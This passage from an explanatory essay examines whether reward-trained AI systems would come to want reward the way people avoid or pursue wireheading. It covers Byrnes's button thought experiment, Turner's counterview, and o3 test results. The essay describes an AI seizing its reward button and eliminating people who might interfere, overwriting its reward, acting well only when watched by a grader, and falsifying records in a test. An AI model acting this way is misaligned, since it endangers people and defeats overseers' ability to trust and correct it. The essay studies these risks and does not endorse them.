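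He compares the button to an addictive drug, since hearing about it would not be enough to make the AI want to press it. But the AI would not need millions of presses to develop that desire. Similarly, after one delicious meal, a person can plan a return to the restaurant, including the booking and the bus route.

The owner could then offer to press the button in exchange for work. In one of Byrnes's examples, the AI gets $100,000 to invest. If it makes a billion dollars, and a year of checking shows that it broke no laws, the owner presses the button. Byrnes calls this a terrible plan. A capable enough AI would do better to seize the button and get rid of anyone who might interfere with it.

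Yet he insists that an AI can want the button pressed without wanting reward, just as a hungry person can want to eat without wanting the reward that eating leads to. If an AI that wanted reward learned that someone had disconnected the button, it would lose interest in presses immediately. An AI that wanted presses would go on working for them at first, like the rats that pressed a lever for a cue after they had stopped wanting the sugar water. It would also have no reason to overwrite its reward in memory, because that would not get the button pressed.

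If the AI keeps learning, the two motives tend to converge. Suppose it values a button press at 10, but the press brings no reward. With a learning rate of 0.3, that value would fall to 7 after one press, 4.9 after two and 3.4 after three. Byrnes says that an AI that mistakenly came to want other red buttons would soon find them unsatisfying. An AI that somehow tried overwriting its reward would learn from that too, and might come to prefer it. Byrnes relies on computer security to prevent this, but doesn't expect that security to hold against a superintelligent AI.

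Someone in the discussion contrasted this with Turner's example of a robot that gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot comes to care about tidying and doesn't care about the button that delivers its reward. Byrnes thinks both accounts are right. Turner denies that a trained AI must come to want the button pressed, and Byrnes says that a developer could make it want that.

A developer could also hide the button, so that reward follows directly from, say, sending a good email. Byrnes expects this to create a different problem, because the AI might learn to value seeming to do the task rather than doing it, and to avoid being caught rather than to avoid misbehaving. The late version of o3 behaved somewhat like this, keeping its promises mostly when it thought the grader cared.

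### How far the comparison with people goes

Most people learned their values from reward and still say they would refuse to wirehead. This makes it more plausible that a trained AI would refuse too, but how much more depends on whether the AI resembles people in the ways that lead them to refuse.

The difference in *prior knowledge* weakens the inference from humans to AI systems most. By the time a child hears of reward signals, the thought of sweets already predicts the whole reward, so the value of the thought of the signal stays at 0. A language model can think about both its task and its grader from the first round. If the values of both thoughts start at 0, the reward is 10 and the learning rate is 0.3, the first prediction error is 10. Each value then rises to 3. The next error is 10 − 6 = 4, so each value rises to 4.2. Both eventually settle at 5.

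*More training, and more varied training,* makes this worse. Suppose the model practises ten tasks equally often, and thinks of the grader during all of them but of each task only while doing it. By the same rule, the thought of the grader ends at about 9.1 and the thought of each task at about 0.9. Real networks may not divide credit so neatly, and a model may not think of its grader every time. But Højmark and colleagues also expect more reinforcement learning to favour attention to the grader, because that attention helps in almost every environment. A model also makes far more attempts than a person could. If it cheats successfully once in 100,000 attempts, a million attempts will produce about ten successes for training to strengthen.

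People have physical reasons to refuse wireheading that software would not share. An electrode requires surgery, a drug can kill, and an addict usually becomes less able to get what he wants. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's button noted that an AI might become more capable as it pursued reward, and so have less reason to hold back. This weakens the inference from humans to AI systems, but only to the extent that people refuse for practical reasons.

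People also have many competing drives, including hunger, curiosity and the wish for company, and credit goes to whatever satisfies each of them. Another participant observed that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, and suspected that an AI might come to reject its attachment to the button in the same way. Byrnes answered that addicts feel this way because they want other things too, which is why his plan begins by switching off the AI's other drives. He compared the result to depression, in which everything a person used to enjoy loses its appeal. People's refusal to wirehead is therefore a poor guide to what an AI with a single source of reward would do.

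The human comparison is a somewhat better guide to language models, which developers train towards several aims. After further training, including safety training, the released o3 followed the hint in the toy environment less often. In a test designed to tempt it to falsify records, its rate of misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and the rate at which it reasoned about scoring and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now acted well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its other reasons.

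An AI's ability to edit itself could make wireheading more or less likely. People rarely alter their own reward systems partly because they have few ways to do it. An AI with access to its own code would always have a way, so human behavior is weaker evidence of what it would do. But the AI could also use that access to make a refusal last. Portenoy's patient had to beg her family to keep the stimulator from her, whereas an AI that valued other things more than reward might remove the craving. Self-editing would help an AI act on whatever values it already had, including a desire for reward.

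*Learning after deployment* is the one respect in which some current systems may be safer than people. Trying the wire would change Ruth, because her brain never stops learning. A language model whose developers have stopped updating it can cheat repeatedly without becoming more inclined to cheat. The inference from people's refusal to wirehead is therefore stronger for such a model, as long as training has not already taught it to pursue reward. Some of Turner's critics expect the first AIs with human-level abilities to keep learning from reward while they work. Those AIs could become attached to reward through experience, as people do with drugs.
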